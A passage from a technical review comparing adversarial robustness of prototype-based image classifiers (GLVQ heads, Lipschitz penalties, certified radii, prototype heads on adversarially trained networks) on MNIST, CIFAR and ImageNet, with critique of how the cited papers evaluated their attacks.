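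For GLVQ on Imagenette, the mean rose from 0.387 to 0.414, a difference smaller than one standard deviation. The attack was also unstable. The result for the standard network with a linear head moved from 0.36 to 0.46 between two runs, even though that model does not use the penalty. That change is larger than GLVQ's apparent gain, and 0.46 would put the linear head ahead of both GLVQ models.

Constrained GLVQ did somewhat better against the gradient attacks. On CIFAR-10 it was the most robust of the six models under both the fast gradient sign method and PGD. On Imagenette it led under the fast gradient sign method at budgets above about 4/255, though its accuracy was only 10.8% at the largest budget, 17/255. Under PGD on Imagenette, the constrained SVM did better than constrained GLVQ at the budgets where accuracy was still substantial.

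The paper is inconsistent about the other two heads. Khan and colleagues write in the results that the penalty clearly helped these heads at small budgets on both photograph datasets, but they write in the discussion that the improvement was confined to MNIST.

### How far to trust the comparison

At 0.20 on MNIST, the standard models are certainly not robust, because their accuracy under attack is already about zero. The 53% is only an upper limit, since a stronger attack could lower it. Khan and colleagues started PGD from one random point per image and didn't run AutoAttack, and they list both as limitations.

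The gradient attacks also differed between heads. They were designed to increase cross-entropy, the usual training loss for networks, on the linear and SVM heads, but the GLVQ cost on the GLVQ head. Khan and colleagues rewrote the SVM as a linear layer so that the usual attacks would apply to it, and they could have done the same with the one-prototype GLVQ head. Running identical attacks on all three would show whether part of the GLVQ advantage comes from a less effective attack.

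An earlier version of this work, *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (Khalid and Paaßen, 2026), presented the same theorem in April and tested four models against only the fast gradient sign method. It reported that constrained GLVQ, with a target of L = 1, was consistently the most robust. In the longer paper that followed, Khan and colleagues found that the penalty has almost no effect at targets that high. They also disclosed that in preliminary experiments with L = 1 they had mistakenly included the penalty in the quantity the attack tried to raise, which made the constrained models look much more robust than they were. They don't say whether this mistake affected the April results, but it would explain how an inactive penalty could seem to help. The newer results, which use a lower target and stronger attacks, should replace the April ones.

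None of the six models was adversarially trained, so the experiment can't show whether the method is competitive with adversarial training, but older results give some idea. Under L-infinity, the adversarially trained network that Schott and colleagues attacked in 2018 kept 88% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. GLVQ with L-infinity distance on raw pixels has a certified accuracy well above 53% even at 0.3, so this much simpler model is certainly more robust at 0.20 than constrained GLVQ.

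Under L2 the comparison is closer. The mean perturbation needed to fool Sitawarin and Wagner's adversarially trained MNIST network was 2.83 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 2.93 for constrained GLVQ. The penalty takes less computation than adversarial training, so the result would be useful if it held under stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, Khan and colleagues cite a TRADES network with 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under 20-step PGD. None of their own six models reached 80%, even without an attack.

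### A prototype network with its own guarantee

*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee for a different kind of prototype model. The model's learned reference points, called components, are shared between classes. Each class has weights for the components that should be present and for those that should be absent.

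One of their models, for instance, recognises a 7 partly by a corner at the upper right and partly by the absence of a circle. Suppose the corner has a weight of 0.6 and the absence of a circle 0.4. If the model detects the corner with probability 0.9 and a circle with probability 0.2, the score for 7 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. The model assigns the label with the highest score.

The probability of detecting a component is e^(−d/σ), where d is its distance from the image and σ sets how fast the probability falls. A perturbation of length r changes d by at most r, so it can multiply or divide each probability by at most e^(r/σ). If the classes use only components that should be present, and all share the same σ, the right class stays ahead as long as

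r < (σ/2) × ln(score of right class / highest score of any other class)

With scores of 0.6 and 0.2 and σ = 2, the safe radius is about 1.1. Components that should be absent lead to a quadratic equation instead, but the reasoning is the same. Saralajew and colleagues also used the formula as a training objective.

They tested the models on MNIST with AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 1. The models had only 20 components in total or two GLVQ prototypes per class. The models in the table use squared distances, for which the guarantee is weaker.

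| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| Component model | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| Component model trained on the guarantee | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| Component model, tangent distance | 95.9% | 84.5% | 0.0% |
| GLVQ, tangent distance | 94.1% | 81.4% | 63.7% |

Training on the guarantee raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by five points. The model with the highest accuracy under attack had no certified accuracy. The guarantee is evidently very loose here, so it is a poor way to rank these models. The guarantee did better with plain distances, where the component model trained on it had a certified accuracy of 35.0%, compared with 32.4% for GLVQ. But the older tangent version of GLVQ had by far the highest certified accuracy, and its accuracy under attack was within about three points of the best.

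Beyond MNIST, Saralajew and colleagues measured only clean accuracy. They put the component model on a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt-tiny, and reached 87.8% on bird species, 93.0% on car models and 93.9% on pet breeds. Each figure was higher than those of the three earlier prototype networks they compared it with.

The guarantee doesn't extend to the deep models either. Because their prototypes sit on top of a network, extending it to pixels would require a limit on L. These models also compare embeddings using a form of dot product, while the proof requires the exponential of a distance. Saralajew and colleagues had tried using the exponential in deep networks but couldn't train them reliably.

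### Prototypes on adversarially trained networks

A prototype head can also go on a network that is already robust. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) does this with some of the leading networks from RobustBench. The last layer normally scores each class by multiplying the embedding by a vector of weights. The paper argues that in a high-dimensional space, most of these vectors are nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so most scores are close to zero and a small shift changes them by a large proportion.

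If an embedding has length 10 and a class vector of length 1 lies at 85 degrees to it, their dot product is 0.87, and moving the embedding by 1 along the class vector more than doubles it. If the class instead has a prototype of length 10 in the same direction as the class vector, the embedding is 13.5 from the prototype, and the same move changes that distance by at most 7%.

But the label depends on which class scores highest, not on the proportional change in one score. With one fixed prototype per class, the boundaries between classes are flat, as they are with an ordinary last layer. The paper acknowledges that its analysis covers only individual scores, and its tests suggest that distance alone isn't enough. On one ImageNet network, a plain distance head lowered robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%.

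The proposed head therefore combines two prototypes for each class. One is a running average of the class's embeddings during training. The other is the average embedding of the images in the current batch that the ordinary classifier assigns to that class. A small trained layer mixes the two, and each image gets the label of the nearest mixed prototype. An image's label can thus depend on the other images in its batch.

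This makes the head difficult to attack with gradients, because a small perturbation can move an image from one batch average to another and shift the prototypes abruptly. In preliminary experiments, the apparent robustness of a version with only the batch prototypes came from gradient masking. The final evaluation therefore attacks both the ordinary classifier and a smoothed copy of the new head, then tests the real model on the resulting images. It also uses Square Attack, which needs no gradients, and reports the lowest accuracy across these attacks.

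The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, for three of the eight networks. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Adversarially trained network | Original head | Mixed prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% / 74.1% | 91.9% / 76.4% |
| Jia and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% / 58.0% | 82.8% / 63.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, ImageNet | 78.5% / 58.3% | 78.0% / 60.6% |

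Across all the networks, robust accuracy rose by 1.6 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 to 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 to 2.7 on ImageNet. The CIFAR tests used only 2,500 images, a quarter of the test set, so each accuracy has a standard error of nearly one point. The smallest gains could therefore be chance.

The larger risk is that the attacks were better suited to the original heads. They followed the original model's gradients, but attacked the new model only through substitutes and a gradient-free search. If a better attack fooled the mixed head on two or three more images per hundred, most of the gains would disappear. Even if the measured gains are accurate, nearly all of the robustness comes from the adversarially trained network, and the prototypes add a few percentage points.

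Adversarial training can also include prototypes from the start. In *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) train the network on clean and perturbed images but adjust the prototypes on clean images only, so that attacks don't shift them. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they report higher clean accuracy than other forms of adversarial training and describe the robustness as competitive.
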